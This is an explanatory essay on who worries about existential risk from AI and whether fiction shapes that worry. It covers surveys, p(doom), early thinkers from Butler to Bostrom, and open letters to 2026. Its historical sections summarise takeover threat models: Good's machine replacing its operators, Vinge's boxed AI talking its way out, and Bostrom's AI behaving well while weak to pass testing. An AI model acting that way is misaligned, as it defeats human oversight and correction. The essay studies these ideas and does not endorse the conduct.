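# Who worries about existential risk from AI, and how fiction shapes that worry

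## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People who worry about this risk usually argue that engineers may eventually build systems more capable than people, and that those systems may have goals people do not share. They argue that such a system would probably resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals, because either would keep it from achieving the goals it already has. Critics doubt that anyone can build such systems soon, or that the systems would behave this way. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that they would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves.

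People also argue about those who worry about AI risk, and two claims recur. The outsider claim is that the worriers are philosophers, physicists, writers and billionaires, and that the people who build AI systems do not share their fears. The fiction claim is that the worry comes from science fiction. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the objections to AI risk into a taxonomy and includes versions of both claims. It has entries for "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" and "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried", and "Terminator-like fantasies" is one of the many insults Yampolskiy collected. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who takes the risk seriously, files the two entries under "biased objections".

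### How proponents put the claims

An early statement joining the two came in 2009, when a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, reported that it was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" (quoted by Yampolskiy).

The outsider claim became common in the press in 2015, after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all voiced concern. One example is Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Ramez Naam, who had worked at Microsoft, pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher or had, to his knowledge, worked substantially with AI. He then turned to people who had. The first was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who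 thought the popular dystopian vision confused intelligence with autonomy.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been one of the claim's most persistent advocates. He told the Boston radio station WBUR (2016) that Hawking and Musk were wrong to fear robots, and talked of people "not in AI who have misinterpreted AI". The next summer Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation and asked for regulation. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Brooks replied that the conversation might start with the self-driving system in Musk's own cars.

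In a long essay from September 2017, Brooks gives his view in more detail, including how he thinks the idea spread that very capable machines might not share human values. He says researchers find an interesting problem and promote it as urgent, and then "AI hangers-on" take it up and "turn it into an existential problem for mankind" (Brooks, 2017). Because this account starts with researchers promoting the problem, it is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody in the field is concerned. It is also harder to test, since it requires evidence about who exaggerated whose view.

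The claim has also shifted over time. In a reply to Naam, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* says that around 2007 the standard response was to tell people to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed in the risk. Once famous scientists and businesspeople did, the response became that no real experts agreed. By September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, was making the opposite claim, that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, does not deny that many of the builders are worried, but argues that the industry has imposed its own story on the public by drawing on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines. He therefore treats the builders' concern as a reason for suspicion. Other builders dismiss the risk. NDTV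 Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng, who led AI work at Google and Baidu, told an audience in New Delhi that talk of AI wiping out humanity was "ridiculous" and served companies as publicity.

The best-known short version of the fiction claim comes from Matthew Green, a cryptographer. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes him as dividing the "AI safety" community between those with possibly addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". This division leaves out people who fear loss of control on technical grounds. More recently, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged policymakers not to act on such fears. "It's science fiction", he said in an interview described in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

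Drezner, who has written about popular culture and international politics, accepts that fiction is everywhere in the debate but explains it differently. People judge new problems by the examples that come most easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. There are few historical examples of a technology ending the world, so experts and laypeople borrow from films. He points out that the investor Ian Hogarth referred to *Jurassic Park* when warning about AI in the *Financial Times*. On this view, people use images from fiction to describe the worry, and those images may affect how audiences respond to it, but fiction did not cause it.

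### Existential risk, AGI and p(doom)

In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, began his definition of existential risk with threats that "might wipe out humanity". The term also covers futures in which people survive but can never again decide anything important for themselves. It does not cover the Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's population, because the survivors' descendants recovered. Survey questions often mention only extinction or only some "catastrophe", and answers to one kind of question can't be treated as answers to the other.

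Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each survey team defines it somewhat differently, and respondents' forecasts change with the wording. Brooks uses a very different definition, under which AGI means autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world, with a continuing existence of their own. He thinks such agents are possible in principle but very far off. A program that did most office work without a lasting existence would not meet his definition but might meet the first one. Two people who expect the same machines could therefore disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

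The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It dates from online discussions of around 2009 and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. An insurer can compute the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past cases from which to compute p(doom), so it expresses a degree of belief. Huang and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, disagreed publicly about this in October 2026. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports Huang's objection that Hinton's figure of 10% or more was not scientific merely because a scientist had given it. Hinton answered that nobody could accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. This applies equally to his own figure and to Huang's, which is close to zero for extinction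 by 2030.

Published p(doom) figures are also answers to different questions. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against comparing the estimates directly, because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and that, if it arrives, the chance of catastrophe this century is 20%. A newspaper could report any of three answers as her p(doom): 20% if the question assumes AGI will arrive, 10% for the century as a whole (0.5 × 0.2, assuming that only AGI could cause the catastrophe), or perhaps 1% if the question covers only the years to 2035.

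### Four groups that the debate runs together

"The people who build AI" is a loose phrase. Most surveys use "AI researcher" to mean someone who publishes on AI or machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. A machine learning engineer builds or runs such systems for a living, whether or not they publish. An AI safety researcher works mainly on preventing harm from advanced systems, including loss of control. Outside commentators, such as philosophers, physicists, novelists, journalists and investors, speak about the risk but do none of this work.

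The groups overlap, which makes some people hard to classify. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, studying how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He is a safety researcher at a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems, so each side can classify him as it likes. Executives are a difficult case too, because a person can run an AI company, or supply one with chips, without having trained a model. The only safe rule is to sort people by their work, never by their opinions. If builders who become worried are reclassified as "safety people", and safety people count as outsiders, no evidence could contradict the outsider claim.

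People also disagree about whose opinion should matter. Yampolskiy accepts that anyone who has seen *Terminator* feels entitled to comment, but he thinks most AI researchers are the wrong experts too. He writes that someone who knows all about cement does not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. A defender of the outsider claim could reply that safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried, so their concern is not independent evidence. Both points have some force, which is a good reason to report the groups separately.

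Machine learning engineers are the group we know least about. Survey teams mostly sample people who publish at large conferences, because their names and contact details are easy to find. There is no similar list of engineers, many of whom publish nothing. Yet the outsider claim is often about them. Slate Star Codex quotes the *Popular Science* article as defining genuine researchers as "people who grapple with making systems that work at all", which describes a practising engineer at least as well as someone who writes theoretical papers. Surveys of published researchers are therefore evidence about the claim only to the extent that those researchers and engineers think alike.

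### Real, probable, or the main worry

A person can be "worried about AI" in more than one sense. A survey might ask whether they think the risk is real, how probable they think it is, or whether it is what worries them most. An engineer might think AI could cause extinction, put the chance at 3%, and worry mostly about fraud. She would count as worried in a survey that asked the first question and unworried in one that asked the third.

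Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, make much the same distinctions, although their stated aim is to classify the mistakes of sceptics. They separate "denialism", which dismisses the danger, from "skepticism", which accepts some danger but doubts its extent, and they give a separate heading to the view that something else takes priority. These distinctions are useful even to readers who think the sceptics are right.

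Public statements often answer only one of these questions. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says he is less worried about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. That ranking alone is compatible with a wide range of probabilities for extinction. Ng has given different kinds of answer at different times. In the earlier remarks that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, he held that the future was too uncertain for such concerns to be worth considering, and preferred to work on immediate problems. In New Delhi he denied that the risk is real, saying "technology just doesn't work that way".

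### Response rate and self-selection

The response rate of a survey is the share of invited people who answer it. Self-selection is the distortion that results when the people who choose to answer differ from those who do not. Suppose a survey team invites 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are worried about existential risk. If the worried researchers answer more often because the topic interests them, they will make up more than 30% of the respondents.

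| | Invited | Share who answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Not worried | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |

Of the 160 people who answer, 90 (56%) are worried, although the true share is 30%. Inviting 10,000 people would not help, because the same response rates would produce 900 worried answers out of 1,600, which is again 56%. A survey can also understate worry if worried researchers avoid it or annoyed sceptics are eager to answer.

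A low response rate leaves room for error but does not prove that a result is wrong. Had both groups answered at 16%, the survey would have found the correct 30%. But because 840 people did not answer, the 90 worried responses are consistent with a true share anywhere from 9% (if no non-respondents are worried) to 93% (if all of them are). If 800 of the 1,000 had answered and 56% of those were worried, the true share could lie only between 45% and 65%. Survey teams can reduce the uncertainty by comparing respondents with non-respondents on known traits such as seniority or country, or by keeping the topic out of the invitation. The problem is worse for open letters because there is usually no way to know how many people saw the letter and declined to sign.

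### What would confirm or refute each claim

The version of the outsider claim worth testing is that concern is rare among people who build AI and much more common among outsiders. Few of the claim's defenders mean literally that no builder is worried, which a single worried builder would refute. A survey with a high response rate would be good evidence for the weaker version if very few researchers and engineers gave the risk more than a negligible probability, while outside commentators who answered the same question gave far higher figures. Similar figures in both groups would refute it, and so would a large minority of worried builders.

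Lists of names cannot decide the matter, because they show that some people hold a view without showing what share of the field does. Naam cited well-known sceptics, and Slate Star Codex replied with a list of eminent researchers who had expressed concern or expected machines to surpass people.

The fiction claim is harder to test because it is about causes. If it is true, people who have seen or read more stories about hostile machines should worry more than others of the same age and with the same interest in technology. Showing such a story to a randomly chosen group should also raise their estimates of the risk, and the rise should last. What people worry about is also evidence. Brooks distinguishes machines that fail to share human values from machines that come to dislike people and decide to destroy them, and he calls only the latter a popular fantasy in Hollywood. The fiction claim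 is therefore stronger if worried people mostly describe malice, and weaker if they mostly describe badly specified goals and can trace the idea to technical arguments. Such evidence would help explain where the belief came from, but would not show whether it is true.

Asking researchers about other people's fears is a weaker test of either claim. Grace (2017) describes a survey that asked machine learning researchers to rate, on a five-point scale, the extent to which concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher may well think that most public fear rests on misunderstanding and still give the risk a probability of 10%. The fiction claim could also be true of cinema audiences but not of researchers, so it needs to be tested separately in each group.

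## The historical record: who raised the alarm before 2015

The idea that machines might one day rule people is older than the computer. Its first well-known advocate was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". Butler treated later machines as descendants of the lever, the wedge and the pulley, much as Charles Darwin had treated species four years earlier. He thought machines were developing far faster than animals and plants, and that people were helping them by giving them the power to regulate themselves. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes Butler's conclusion that people would become "the inferior race" and should destroy every machine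 while they still could.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. Two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extensions of the human body, which is nearly the opposite view. He then reworked the letter for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. In the novel, the people of Erewhon destroyed most of their machines after a professor persuaded them that the machines would otherwise take over. Some reviewers read this part of the book as a joke at Darwin's expense, which Butler denied.

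The rebelling machine in its familiar form comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech playwright and journalist Karel Čapek, first performed in 1921. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers and sells them around the world. Čapek called them robots, from a Czech word for forced labour. They rebel only after one of the factory's scientists makes them more like people, and they kill everyone except one man. The danger in the play therefore comes from human feelings such as resentment. Čapek was writing about labour and mass production. Thinking machines did not yet exist, so neither he nor Butler had any technical knowledge of them.

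### Turing's two radio talks

Alan Turing, a mathematician who had helped to invent the computer, was the first person with that kind of knowledge to raise the possibility in public, which he did twice on BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the discussion programme *The '51 Society*, he said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would probably soon overtake people. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

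*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the other talk, in which Turing considered what would follow if a machine thought more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people kept it subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger was remote, though not astronomically so, and that it would come within the next thousand years if it came at all. Both talks are light in tone, and neither proposes any action. Turing took the picture of a takeover from a novel but gave his own reasons for expecting one.

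### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) adapts a lecture he gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. It begins with the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does. People had used this belief to dismiss Butler. Wiener thought learning programs had already disproved it.

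Wiener's example was checkers. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces on the board and how freely they can move, then chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time to review earlier games and adjusts the weights to best fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could clearly beat its author, who had chosen the factors but not the weights it used to win.

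Wiener accepted that people can probably come to understand any machine eventually, but they may not do so before it has finished its task. A way to stop the machine does not solve this, because the operator also has to know in time that something is going wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position.

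Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong goal. He expected that learning machines would be used to decide when to launch weapons in a nuclear war. Engineers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In a more everyday example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he found out that he should have stopped. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine that is too fast to correct had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

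The war machine in Wiener's argument obeys its instructions exactly, unlike Čapek's robots, which kill people because they have stopped obeying. But Wiener also used the older picture of machines that rebel. He compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and subservient, and he thought complete intelligence was incompatible with complete subservience. He wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines improved. This part of the paper is closer to *R.U.R.*, and he gives much less evidence for it.

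Wiener used stories mainly to explain what happens when a powerful agent takes a request literally. He cited the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie of the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. His reasoning from the checkers program and the war game does not depend on these stories. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness", because people did not bother to work out what machines could and could not do.

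### The reply from the man who built the checkers program

The learning program Wiener had in mind was the work of Arthur Samuel, a machine learning pioneer at IBM. Samuel disagreed with him completely and replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main passage.

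This answers Čapek well but Wiener less well, because Wiener's war machine has only the intentions its programmers gave it and causes a disaster because those intentions were wrong. Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about whether people would understand machines in time to control them. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's view that people must understand more than the machine does in order to instruct it, and that their control over machines will grow with their understanding. Wiener thought the understanding could arrive too late. Samuel allowed one exception, that someone might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of people, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

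Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in his later years, and pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. At that time, Wiener believed computers would always be far simpler than the brain. Wiener's 1960 paper suggests instead that he changed his mind because programs like Samuel's had begun to learn. Samuel also thought the benefits of computers had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. But by 1981 nobody had built the kind of machines Wiener feared most, so those benefits were weak evidence against his fears.

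### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and helped to run some of the first electronic computers there. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, says the two men discussed intelligent machines even then. In a 1959 paper quoted by Muehlhauser, Good wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The paper already contained the central idea of his famous argument, which Barrat traces to 1960, when IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns.

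The full version, Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is often dated 1965 and grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people were able to design the first one, a better designer should be able to improve on it.
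4. The improved machines could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided that the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The weak point is step 4, because the first three steps do not imply that the improvements will be large or that they will continue. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability. If each generation is 50% better than the one before, the next four score 150, 225, 338 and 506. If the first improvement is 50 points but each later one is half the size of the last, they score 150, 175, 188 and 194, and no machine ever reaches 200. Good's premises are compatible with both cases. People who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion usually expect something like the second.

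Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early. The first sentence of his paper says that human survival depends on it, and Barrat thinks he had in mind problems such as the nuclear arms race. Barrat also complains that later writers tend to leave out his condition that the machine be docile. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints the whole paragraph, in which Good also says it is curious that people so seldom make his point outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

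By 1970 Good was more worried about control. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Leslie Pendleton, his longtime assistant, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In autobiographical notes from the late 1990s, Good wrote that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction".

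Wiener and Good explained different things that the old story left out. Wiener explained how a machine could do great harm without hating anyone. Good explained why people might be unable to correct the mistake afterwards, since the machine would by then be better than them at planning and persuading. Good had already said in 1959 that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not discuss how an aim that sounds right could turn out wrong, which was Wiener's subject.

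### Scientists and novelists

By the 1960s AI research and fiction were influencing each other. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*. Good had by then been writing about human extinction for nearly a decade. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, also advised Kubrick on the film, whose murderous HAL is the best-known hostile computer in cinema. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits "Minsky and Good" with the discovery that made HAL possible.

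Muehlhauser also lists Minsky's afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names* among the works on machines that follow their instructions with results nobody intended. In his timeline, the earliest source of several ideas is a novel or story. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines built to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. The story came 13 years before Wiener's similar point about purposes, though Wiener does not mention it. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) describes a program that spreads between computers, improves itself, and fakes its own death to gather strength in secret.

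Novelists reached some of these ideas first, and Turing, Wiener and Good all acknowledged stories in print, which gives some support to the claim that fiction shaped the worry. The record is much less clear about whether the stories caused it. Turing could have made his argument without *Erewhon*, and a novelist and a mathematician may reach the same idea separately because it follows fairly easily from imagining a capable machine with a badly chosen instruction.

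### From Moravec to Yudkowsky's institute

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but that people had little choice except to keep developing them. He argued that a culture that stopped developing would sooner or later meet a deadly virus or an asteroid it could not handle. He regarded the machines as humanity's descendants and was fairly content for them to inherit the future.

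Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote admired science fiction, is the clearest case of someone in both camps. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He relied on Good's argument and said that science fiction writers had been the first to feel its force, because they found they could not write plausibly about what would come next.

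Vinge also argued that locking such a machine up would not work. Muehlhauser quotes his thought experiment, in which the reader is held prisoner at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly. For every minute a jailer spends thinking, the prisoner has nearly two years, and over time would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to release. The argument combines Wiener's concern about speed with Good's about persuasion.

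Bill Joy brought the subject to a much larger audience in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written important parts of the Unix operating system, but he did not work on AI. He feared robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. He said a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had started him worrying, and also discussed Moravec's work. He recalled reading Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein as a boy but did not offer their stories as evidence.

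The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged 20, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would not be kind by default, and the institute turned to making it safe. Yudkowsky has written that he committed himself to the subject as a teenager after reading a passage in a collection of Vinge's stories, though the passage was Vinge's commentary rather than part of a story.

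The Singularity Institute nevertheless tried to separate its argument from the films. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", it described a robot rebellion driven by resentment as "the stuff of science fiction". It said the more plausible danger was that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. Yudkowsky's online essays, and later his Harry Potter fan fiction, drew in many of the people who came to work on the problem.

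### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had discussed these ideas since the 1990s, partly on an internet mailing list that Yudkowsky also used. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined Wiener's and Good's arguments. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. He also argued that a machine would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, whatever its goal. A machine told to make paperclips might therefore turn the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Such a system could also behave well while it was weak, which would make testing unreliable. Brundage (2015), who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it.

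Elon Musk brought up *Terminator* in a television interview in June 2014. In August he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

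Hawking's earlier article in *The Independent* that May took the new film *Transcendence* as its starting point and warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. One of his three co-authors was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook. The headline named only Hawking, which could make the argument look more like an outsider's than it was. Journalists continued to use fiction to introduce the subject. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, an article about a philosopher's worries, begins with a one-page story from 1954 in which engineers connect all the computers in the universe.

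### Were they outsiders?

| Name and date | Occupation | Closest work to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Sheep farmer, later novelist | None |
| Čapek, 1921 | Playwright and journalist | None |
| Turing, 1951 | Mathematician | Computer design, early chess program |
| Wiener, 1960 | Mathematician | Theory of control and feedback |
| Good, 1965 | Statistician | Wartime computers, study of the Perceptron |
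| Moravec, 1988 | Roboticist | Building robots |
| Vinge, 1993 | Mathematician and novelist | Teaching mathematics and computing |
| Joy, 2000 | Software engineer | Operating systems |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Self-taught writer | Theoretical writing on AI |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Philosopher | Theoretical writing on AI |
| Hawking, 2014 | Physicist | None |
| Musk, 2014 | Entrepreneur | Investment in AI companies |

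The outsider claim fits the bottom half of this table much better than the middle. Turing, Wiener and Good supplied most of the argument, and all three knew computing well. Joy, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hawking and Musk turned it into a public cause, and none of them built learning systems for a living. Russell was an exception, and so was Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. A defender of the claim could point out that Wiener was a theorist, and that Samuel, who had built the learning program, thought him badly wrong. But that reply depends on a narrow definition of a builder, which very few people met in 1960.

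This list leaves out everyone who said nothing, and later readers chose who is on it. Turing's prediction took up a few sentences of a radio programme, and people remember it largely because Turing made it. Muehlhauser set out to record the first appearance of each new idea, so his timeline would look the same whether 1% or 60% of researchers had agreed with those ideas.

In 1964, Burck reported on several other leading figures in AI, some of whom expected extraordinary progress. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of what is now Carnegie Mellon University, believed that a program would one day do practically everything a human brain can do. Simon stood by his 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Burck does not report that any of the three feared losing control. The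 psychologist Ulric Neisser had a different fear, that people would hand social and military decisions to machines too shallow to make them well.

A journalist who wanted to calm his readers chose these few people, so we can't infer from them how common the worry was either. They do show that someone could expect machines to surpass people and say nothing about danger. Minsky himself would count as unworried if we had only the evidence from 1964. Twenty years later, in his afterword to Vinge's story, he warned about the risks of giving powerful machines instructions without understanding how they would carry them out.

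## Signed statements and public warnings since 2015

Until 2014, people who warned about AI mostly wrote and spoke as individuals. From 2015 they also signed joint statements, and journalists and politicians began to cite the lists of signatories as evidence of what experts believe. Five statements have drawn most of the attention.

| Date | Statement | What the signers asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
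| January 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence | More research on making AI systems do what people want | 11,251 |
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
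| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | 134,015 |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | US support for tools that could control the pace of automated AI development | 1,324 by early August |

### The 2015 letter

The first statement, an open letter, followed a private conference of AI leaders and risk researchers. According to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, the organisers were the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with large risks from technology, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the conference. The institute announced the letter on 11 January 2015 (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then.

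The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends research "aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial" and attaches a list of possible projects. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction.

Nearly all of the first 35 names on the institute's list belong to AI researchers or founders of AI companies. Tallinn, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking come after them. Two of the first four, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had chaired the professional society's panel that in 2009 was sceptical of futurists and science fiction authors. The list also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the version that *AI Magazine* printed as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes the novelist Vernor Vinge. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time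 the magazine went to press. According to an editor's note, they included journalists, teachers, artists and filmmakers as well as computer scientists.

The early signatures are good evidence that leading researchers thought the subject respectable, but poor evidence that they were worried, because someone who thought catastrophe almost impossible could still want AI systems to do what people intend. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, and so did Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Jensen Huang. Ramez Naam cited Etzioni as a sceptic that same year, and Huang now calls fears of losing control "science fiction".

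### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published its next big letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, it asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would not cover all AI research or products already on sale. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, put the number of signatories at more than 30,000.

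Anyone could add a name online, and in the first days some people added other people's names, including LeCun's. He replied on Twitter that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

The letter gave several reasons for a pause. It described companies in "an out-of-control race", and asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs, or replace humanity. A reader who cared about only one of these could sign. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT interviewed some of the signatories about why they had signed. Many neither expected a pause nor argued for one, and existential risk was not their main concern. But everyone they interviewed thought that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI in an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous way. Many were technologists themselves, and most did not blame the teams building the models.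 Some hoped the letter would give those teams an excuse to slow down.

Given these interviews, it is unsafe to assume that all 30,000 signatories feared extinction. However, "many" is not a percentage, and signatories who agreed to talk to researchers may differ from those who did not. The interviews also do not show that the interviewees thought the existential risk was zero.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

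Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He was still working at Google, which he left that spring so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He told the *New York Times* in May that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

Hinton explained that he had spent much of his career trying to make artificial neural networks learn more as the brain does, assuming that this would improve them. By 2023 he suspected that digital networks already had an advantage over the brain. Engineers can run thousands of copies of one model, let each learn from different data, and combine what they learn by averaging the changes to their internal settings. People have to pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is much slower.

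Bengio's position changed as much. He signed the pause letter in March and in May published an essay on how "rogue" AI systems might arise. He considered both badly chosen goals and people who would deliberately build a dangerous system. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast the technology would move. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI with no goals of its own.

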